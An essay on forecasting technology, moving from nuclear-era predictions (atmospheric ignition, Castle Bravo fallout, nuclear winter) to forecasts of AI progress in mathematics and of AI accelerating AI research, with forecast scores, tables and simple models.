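In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy they released might make nearby nuclei fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

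A fire spreads only if the burning material gains energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy by radiating it away, so the three authors compared the two rates:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

A safety factor above 1 means the reaction dies out. Nobody had good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the calculation used rates far higher than seemed realistic. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature. It fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, which no bomb then under consideration could produce in a large enough volume of air. Including a cooling process that the calculation left out would have raised it.

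Physicists could use theory to rule out a bomb setting the atmosphere on fire because this had to happen in a particular way, and the laws of energy apply whatever people decide to do. They needed only to show that this one outcome was impossible even on pessimistic assumptions, not to predict everything a bomb would do. Their argument still depended on having thought of every way the air might burn, and they recommended more work because the problem was complicated and they had few experiments to rely on.

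### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the predicted yield at 6 to 7 megatons (million tons of TNT) and the actual yield at 15. Fallout covered 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

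Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, think that the real reason for the bomb's unexpectedly large yield may never be known. They suspect a flaw in the original calculations, perhaps in how matter under extreme pressure was represented. They reject the usual explanation, which concerns the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel. It holds that the designers counted on lithium-6 and forgot that lithium-7 also produces tritium, which fuses easily, when fast neutrons hit it. This is plausible because physicists' estimate of how often that reaction happens rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But modern computer codes at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 added little to the yield, and a check at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave similar results.

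The designers had also allowed for a much larger explosion. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that Los Alamos had calculated an upper limit of about 15 megatons and sent it to the test's scientific leaders eleven days before the shot. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already based the safe distances for aircraft on an even higher figure.

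The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations in *The Precipice* (2020). The physicists were right about the atmosphere and wrong about Bravo, and Ord argues that this record is not good enough to risk humanity's future on. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, because the atmosphere calculation was a worst case, while the Bravo figure that proved wrong was a best estimate. Bravo's actual yield stayed within the worst-case estimate.

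Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the bomb would have contaminated inhabited islands even if its yield had been no higher than expected, because the size of a mushroom cloud depends only weakly on yield. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted. But the test's scientists reported that the important winds had been within about ten degrees of the forecast, well inside the normal error.

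The planners of the Castle Bravo test misread an earlier one. Before the 10.4-megaton Mike test in 1952, they had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll, but monitors then found surprisingly little fallout. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, explains that Mike had produced a lot of fallout, but that it blew over open sea while the monitoring seems to have been only on islands. With less money for the next tests, the planners decided to avoid evacuations if they could. Bravo exposed about 665 islanders to excessive doses of radiation.

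Wellerstein considers the disaster "utterly avoidable", even given the uncertainty about yield and weather. Frisch and Peierls had predicted deadly fallout 14 years earlier, and in November 1953 an Air Force officer, Norair Lulejian, estimated that a 10-megaton surface explosion might spread lethal radioactivity 30 to 50 miles downwind. Kunkle and Ristvet report that the planners used Lulejian's method to forecast Bravo's fallout. But some of the contaminated islands were more than a hundred miles away, beyond the range he had estimated. Measurements at sea after Mike might have shown how far the danger extended.

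### The smoke nobody had counted

Fallout was foreseen and then underestimated, but for decades hardly anyone studied what smoke from burning cities might do to the climate. In 1952 Lulejian and an astronomer examined a related question, whether particles thrown up by very large bombs could reflect enough sunlight to cool the Earth, and found no appreciable risk. The American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022) reports that the Weather Bureau, in a 1956 study, considered it conceivable that dust from a nuclear war could start an ice age. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel compared the dust and smoke from a nuclear war to a large volcanic eruption, and concluded that the effects would probably fall within normal variation.

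These studies concentrated on dust. Some work in the mid-1960s had mentioned smoke, but according to Physics Today, nobody calculated its effect until 1982. That year Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight would be lost if a war burned a million square kilometres of forest. Crutzen had recently collected smoke samples in Brazil, and noticed that the 1975 panel had not fully accounted for fires. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues modelled burning cities as well. Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* reported their finding that large regions might stay below freezing for months, even in summer.

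Soot matters more than dust because it absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and can lift it above the rain that would wash it out. A simple calculation shows the scale. If *m* is the mass of soot above each square metre and *k* is how strongly soot absorbs light, then, with the sun overhead,

share of sunlight reaching the ground = e^(−*km*)

If a war put 100 million tonnes of soot into the upper air, spread evenly over the northern hemisphere, there would be about 0.4 grams above each square metre. With a typical *k* of 5 square metres per gram, the share of sunlight passing through the soot would be e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. With 10 million tonnes, it would be about 82 per cent. The result depends mainly on how much soot gets that high, and scientists still disagree about this.

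By the mid-1980s, more detailed models predicted a milder but still ruinous "nuclear fall" instead of an apocalyptic winter. More recent models of a full-scale war again show years of freezing summers. Ross (2025) notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university scientists mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at American weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross thinks their institutions' interests help explain the difference. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds relatively large uncertainty about fires, emissions and how people would respond.

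Nobody foresaw nuclear winter for more than thirty years, although it was foreseeable. People had known for decades that smoke from forest fires could dim the sun thousands of miles away. A good climate model needed computers and measurements that did not exist in 1950, but scientists could have given a rough warning without them. The delay might have mattered enormously, because nobody could have reversed the effect after a war.

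### Too many nuclear states and too little cheap power

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless American efforts succeeded. By 1970 China had become the fifth declared nuclear power, and Israel probably had unacknowledged weapons. India tested a device in 1974. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons.

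Many more countries could have built nuclear weapons. Sweden worked on a bomb and gave up, and South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. A count of capable countries leaves out alliances, treaties and threats, which Tetlock and colleagues think their best forecasters considered. Kennedy's warning was also conditional, and he meant it to change what governments did. It is hard to call his forecast wrong when people acted to prevent what it described. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban most nuclear tests later that year, partly because of the outcry over Bravo, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968.

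Strauss had no such excuse for his best-known forecast. In September 1954, six months after Bravo, he told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". A reactor uses very little fuel, but it is expensive to build, and power companies must still pay for lines and staff. If fuel makes up a third of the cost of electricity, free fuel can cut the price by no more than a third. Engineers knew this at the time, and anyone could have checked Strauss's claim against an electricity company's accounts. Guy Suits, General Electric's head of research, had already ridiculed the idea that atomic power would free people from toil.

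### Von Neumann on a world too small

The mathematician John von Neumann made a similar mistake in June 1955. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for Fortune magazine, he suggested that energy might be free within a few decades, "just like the unmetered air". But he mainly argued about why the effects of technology were becoming harder to contain.

Von Neumann observed that people cannot react much faster than they used to, so they had mostly used faster machines to act over larger distances rather than to finish tasks sooner. A faster ship or telegraph let a government or company control more territory. Having room to expand eased much of the strain for a long time, but by 1955 the largest weapons could affect whole continents, and there was nowhere left to expand. He expected the resulting crisis to grow well beyond earlier patterns by 1980.

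His other main example was the climate. He thought that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He also thought that governments would eventually learn to alter the climate on purpose, and that this would tie countries' affairs together more closely than the threat of war had. He was early and broadly right about carbon dioxide, but deliberate climate control has not arrived.

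Von Neumann saw no point in banning dangerous technologies, because they rest on the same science as useful ones and can't be separated from them. He also thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete solution in advance, and recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence. His advice resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, except that he expected much less time to adapt. An effect can also be fully predictable and still be hard to contain in his sense, as the Marshall Islanders found.

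### A jump that trends would have missed

The research group AI Impacts has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record has been rising by 1 per cent a year and a new device doubles it, the jump equals about 70 years of progress.

The group found only ten events that clearly produced more than a century's progress at once on some measure, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. It searched for likely cases, so jumps are rarer among technologies in general. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. The first bombs were so expensive that the energy released per dollar showed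 no clear jump.

In 1940, Frisch and Peierls predicted the atomic bomb from the behaviour of neutrons, which no one could have done by extrapolating the power of earlier explosives. People who understand how a technology works can therefore sometimes foresee a sudden jump. The rarity of such jumps gives some reason to expect AI capabilities to improve along a trend, but it is little help in predicting their effects. Physicists had known about fallout for years before one test made it a public issue.

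### What AI lacks

Forecasters could foresee the bomb's direct effects despite the speed of its development because they knew the physics, few countries could build one, and people decided when to use it. Of these conditions, AI most clearly lacks the first, a well-understood science. Developers can project fairly well how more computing power will improve a model's predictions of text, but no accepted theory predicts what the model will then be able to do, let alone what people will do with it. Physics still sets some limits, since AI needs chips and electricity, and many experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. But nobody can rule out a particular AI catastrophe as physicists ruled out the bomb igniting the atmosphere.

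AI partly meets the second condition. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, just as only a few governments could afford to separate uranium. But a bomb uses up its scarce material, while anyone with suitable computers can copy a published model. In 1963, a forecaster of nuclear weapons had to consider perhaps two dozen governments. A forecaster of AI must also consider the choices of more than a billion users.

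The third condition, human control, is weakening as people let AI agents choose their own steps. But that control did not make decisions about nuclear weapons easy to predict. Frisch and Peierls misjudged Britain, Franck and colleagues misjudged the American public, and the Bravo planners knew that fallout could be deadly but still left the islanders where they were. AI would be hard to forecast for the same reason even if every system did exactly what its users asked.

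AI's effects are easier to foresee than the bomb's in one respect, because millions of people use each generation of AI before the next arrives, and many of them publish what goes wrong. Secrecy kept nuclear forecasts among a few insiders, and the people of the Marshall Islands had no chance to question the plans for the Bravo test.

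## Forecasts of AI in mathematics

Forecasts about the bomb were mostly secret, and few included a probability. Mathematics is a better test of how well people can forecast AI, because hundreds of people recorded numerical predictions between 2022 and 2026 and computers can check many of the results. Most of these predictions were far too cautious, even though they concerned capabilities, which people have usually foreseen better than effects.

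### Predictions from 2022 to 2025

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people who had predicted unusually accurately in earlier tournaments. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

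Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Both groups also underestimated AI on three other tests, of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four tests, the superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts assigned them 24.6 per cent.

Later forecasts concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved one. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this class, and their median answer was about 2054. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares this and other forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Researchers'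 dates had already proved unstable in the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024).

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In August and September 2025, 277 of them estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The median estimate was 60 per cent, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30 per cent and another quarter more than 81.

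| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% |
| 2022 | Experts in the tournament | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | AI solves a problem of Millennium class | Median date about 2054 |
| 2025 | LEAP experts | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
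| 2025 | Todd | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by the end of 2027 |

### What counted as a solution

Under the wording of the LEAP question, a problem that people and AI solved together would count only if a panel of five specialists agreed that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it alone. The answer also counts as "no" unless the Clay Institute reports that someone has found a solution.

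Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Institute accepts a solution only after a suitable journal has published it, two years have passed and mathematicians generally agree with it. He therefore put the probability at only 2 per cent for 2027, but 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040.

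On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will resolve as "no", even though AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. The experts' 10 per cent would then have a Brier score of 0.01, which is excellent. Todd's 7 per cent, which he calls "woefully off", would score slightly better under the same rules. Neither score would be evidence of foresight about mathematics. The two-year wait matters less for 2030 and hardly at all for 2040, so the experts' forecasts for those years are a better guide to what they thought AI could do.

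The forecasting site Metaculus used different rules in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which required the AI to solve a problem on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast was December 2033 in January 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026, three months before the first solution. Only 17 people had made forecasts by then, so the change may mean little. On Manifold, a play-money market, *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* put the chance at 27 per cent in May 2026. Its title gave the end of 2028 as the deadline, but trading was due to close a year earlier, so some traders may have been betting on different dates.

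The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI credits its solution to mathematicians and AI models working together. That should satisfy LEAP's rule about substantial help, but might not satisfy the Metaculus rule because of the word "independently".

### From Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

Olympiad problems have known answers, and contestants have a few hours to find them. Within 18 months of reaching gold-medal standard, AI had also settled questions that professional mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades.

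| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture (1946): a proposed limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart | False |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem: whether the equations of fluid flow can break down | They can, producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force |
| October 2026 | Local smoothing conjecture (1991): a limit on how sharply waves can focus | True |
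| October 2026 | Exponential Time Hypothesis: that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponentially long to solve | False |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis (1859): a claim that governs how the prime numbers are spread out | True |
| December 2026 | Invariant subspace problem: whether every bounded linear operator on a standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself | No |

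OpenAI's models produced the unit distance, Navier–Stokes and local smoothing results. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Claude also found the counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem. The Clay Institute has not decided who should receive the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate AI, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

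The Navier–Stokes proof was especially fast. On 28 August, OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the problem, and it had a solution within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

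On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses over the next few days. Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the AI had used a favourite trick of his in two problems that "could not be farther apart". Even people who knew the techniques had not expected them to be used this way.

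### Why 2 to 4 per cent can be a large step

The best record of steady progress before these proofs comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. A doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on one. In the summer of 2025, when LEAP's experts made their forecasts, the top score was 19 per cent. Their median forecast was 75 per cent by the end of 2030, and the public's was 50 per cent. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached about 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

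Todd blames part of his error on how he read low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. If a score has just risen from 2 to 4 per cent in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 12 per cent after another two years, while continued doubling gives 64 per cent.

Doubling cannot continue past 50 per cent, because no score can exceed 100. Forecasters can allow for this by using log-odds. If *s* is the share of problems solved,

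log-odds = ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*))

On this scale, steps near the top count for more too, since going from 90 to 95 per cent means halving the remaining failures.

| Change in score | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 0.20 |
| 2% to 4% | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.81 |
| 2% to 40.7% (FrontierMath during 2025) | 3.5 |
| 40.7% to 94% (FrontierMath, January to September 2026) | 3.1 |

A forecaster at the end of 2025 who extended that year's trend by nine months would have predicted a score of about 91 per cent for September 2026, close to the actual 94. That trend starts from a score of 2 per cent, but OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the record to 24 per cent when 2025 began. Starting from 24 per cent gives a much slower pace and a forecast of only about 55 per cent. Even at that pace, the score would have reached 75 per cent in late 2027, three years before the date in LEAP's question.

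People could therefore have foreseen by extrapolation that AI would soon master the benchmark, although the predicted date depended heavily on the starting point they chose. Todd faced a similar choice in early 2025, when he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or give way to the older, slower trend. He often forecast something halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

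### From benchmarks to open problems

A high benchmark score did not guarantee that AI could do original research. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many of LEAP's more cautious experts thought the same, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). One mathematician observed that Olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, while someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Others thought that AI would need a new design before it could invent the necessary concepts.

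The base rate also supported their forecast, since people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. But that rate reflected the work of human mathematicians, and the question was whether AI would work differently. Some of the more optimistic experts argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, and that Navier–Stokes in particular might be solved through numerical exploration.

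Specialists disagreed as well. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said AI was very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems. Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said on an Epoch AI podcast that he always asked AI models for ideas on open problems, and that their suggestions on deep ones were "almost always sort of nonsense". He also said AI was perhaps beginning to settle some mildly interesting conjectures. MICDE's *A proposed public registry* reports that by May another AI project had solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) says it became clear in the middle of that month that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

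By the definitions used for the earlier technologies, AI's solution of a Millennium problem in 2026 was unforeseen, because most forecasters expected it much later. It was foreseeable by the summer of 2025, because Olympiad gold, rapid gains on FrontierMath and the ease of checking proofs were good reasons to consider it a serious possibility within a few years. The case that Olympiad gold in 2025 was foreseeable in 2022 is weaker. The experts gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so their knowledge seems to have helped, but it is hard to identify a method that would have predicted the year. Nobody could have predicted the proofs themselves, for the reason Popper gave.

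### Who saw it coming

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might do it within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's AI, rather than DeepMind's, solved it about 20 months after he spoke. Todd also names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

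That same month, traders on another small play-money market, Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 55 per cent chance to a solution between 2025 and 2029. About a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least a 50 per cent chance by 2030, even though the Clay Institute waits two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize.

Hassabis had grounds for his forecast because he had a particular project in mind. But outsiders could not inspect it, and the head of an AI company has reasons to sound optimistic. Mayland said his own forecast depended more on whether to believe Hassabis than on anything else. He gave Hassabis's statement some weight, which helps explain why his figure for 2030 was about twice the median of both the experts and the other superforecasters.

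Todd thinks this approach would have worked more widely. In his comparison, AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic. He suggests that expecting the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked quite well. That rule fits 18 months of unusually rapid progress, but nobody has yet tested it on a period when progress slowed.

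### Better forecasts for tests than for effects

One group of forecasters predicted the 2025 FrontierMath result almost exactly. Around the start of that year, 421 people forecast the year-end values of various measures, and the research group Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results. Most of the forecasters were recruited through the AI Digest newsletter and social media. Many were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

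| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
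| Americans who call computers and technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters did reasonably well on most of the benchmarks but much worse on revenue and public concern, which depend on how customers and the public respond. Revenue was almost twice the forecast, while public concern was less than a third of the forecast level. Simply assuming that everything would happen faster would therefore not have corrected both errors. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on real-world effects, partly because forecasters had better records to extrapolate from for the benchmarks.

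Their revenue forecasts also started from an old figure, $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the newer figure, tripling would have given only about $19 billion.

### Hydrogen, carbon capture and simple rules

Forecasters have made errors just as large about slower technologies. Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air. The hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide that year. The superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000,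 about 60 times the actual amount.

These errors went in the opposite direction from those about AI. Carbon capture requires companies to build and pay for large plants, while an AI model can take a mathematics test as soon as training ends. The forecasters may have overestimated how fast physical projects move and underestimated how fast software can improve, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and diffusion. Two climate technologies are too few to establish this, but they show that other technologies surprise good forecasters too.

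On the 38 tournament questions that the Institute could score by mid-2025, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

This result is less damaging to the forecasters than it sounds because, as the Institute notes, many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a simple rule does well on both. A rule that assumed no change would have missed Olympiad gold. The comparison supports starting with a trend and departing from it only for a good reason. It doesn't show that a trend line could have predicted AI's original proofs, because in 2022 there were no such proofs on record from which to draw one.

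The tournament's results also gave little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust, because people who made accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried than others about threats to human survival by 2100.

### Revising the forecasts

LEAP lets researchers see how forecasters respond when AI overtakes their forecasts. In November and December 2025, its experts predicted the best score AI would achieve on a set of very hard programming problems. Their median forecast was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. A couple of lucky answers could therefore change the score a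 lot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, compares two sets of forecasts of how much AI will matter by 2040. The 264 experts and superforecasters gave the second set in April and May 2026, nine months after the first. They used a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity ranks 8 and the printing press 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals hardly changed their forecasts, but 15 per cent of the whole group raised theirs by more than one point and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than one point.

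The same survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would take. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had already roughly doubled, as the panel had expected it to do by December.

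A forecast in a fast-moving field can thus be nearly out of date before publication. These forecasters had to revise often to keep up, whereas Tetlock's specialists could leave a judgement about nuclear proliferation unchanged for years. The panel had also finished this survey before AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, so its small upward revision does not show how the experts responded to that summer's mathematical results.

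### Outside mathematics

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 papers OpenAI released in October. One describes a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use throughout signal processing, but the improvement is so slight that he does not expect anyone to use it soon. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes support for many results about which problems are hard, but it does not by itself give companies a faster way to schedule deliveries or design chips.

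Some mathematical discoveries could matter much sooner, as Anthropic and OpenAI suggested in December 2026 when they announced weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Even AI's effect on mathematicians' own jobs is harder to predict. Fortune (2026) reported that federal funding for mathematics research in the United States had fallen by about 72 per cent before AI threatened the profession, and that leading universities were admitting fewer doctoral students for the second year in a row. Anyone measuring AI's effect on the profession will have to separate it from the effects of those cuts.

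Aaronson has no doubt that some ideas in the 372 papers would prove useful once mathematicians understood them, but he did not say which ideas or how long it would take. The Millennium questions on LEAP, Metaculus and Manifold covered only whether AI would find a proof, not how the proof would be used.

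## AI speeding up AI research

When AI gets better at AI research, the next AI may arrive sooner and speed up the research further, a loop that I. J. Good described in the 1960s. If the loop is strong enough, progress will keep accelerating, and forecasters who extrapolate from past progress will fall further behind each year. In November 2026, outside evaluators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. This surprised some of the people who had modelled the question in most detail.

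### A small error that reverses the forecast

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. In a simple model of this feedback loop, the forecast depends on one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given set of computers can do.

Once total research has doubled, the software is 2^*r* times as efficient, so the same computers do research 2^*r* times as fast. But the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one did. Therefore

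time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2 ÷ 2^*r* = 2^(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 87 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, efficiency in the model becomes infinite in just under four years. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so the result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and progress keeps slowing.

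| Doublings of total research | Time needed if *r* = 1.2 | If *r* = 1 | If *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |

The times are multiples of the first doubling time. A researcher who estimated *r* at 1, give or take 0.2, could not tell which column applied. Early data would not help much, because the second doubling would take 87 per cent as long as the first if *r* were 1.2 and 115 per cent as long if it were 0.8, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. An error in the rate of ordinary exponential growth makes a forecast too high or too low, but an error in *r* can lead a researcher to forecast a slowdown instead of an explosion.

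The model also assumes that *r* stays constant and that research never has to wait for experiments. Without the second assumption, progress may slow down instead of accelerating. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments as about equally important. On that weighting, if the stock of computers is fixed, doubling the labour speeds up research only by a factor of √2, and the ratio between the times taken by successive doublings becomes 2^(1 − *r*/2). With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 32 per cent longer than the last instead of 13 per cent less time. Progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2. That threshold would be lower if better software also made experiments cheaper, or if companies kept buying chips.

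### AI 2027 and its grades

The best-known forecast of the loop is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over programming and then research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters called their task "impossible" but included dates and figures so that people could check them later. They considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a good forecasting record. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had predicted training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on AI chip exports.

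Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario with events in February 2026. Measured progress was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace when they averaged across categories, and 75 per cent when they averaged across individual predictions. They later revised the first figure to about 75 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. But the best score on a software-repair benchmark was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, below the 85 per cent they had expected.

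Lifland and Kokotajlo also decided that AI was helping AI researchers less than they had thought, and the loop depends most on that help. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming was by then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Many others had become more cautious during 2025, then abruptly changed their minds. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later he tried some new ones and said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

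### Twice the historical rate

From August to October 2026, staff of the testing organisation METR worked inside Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

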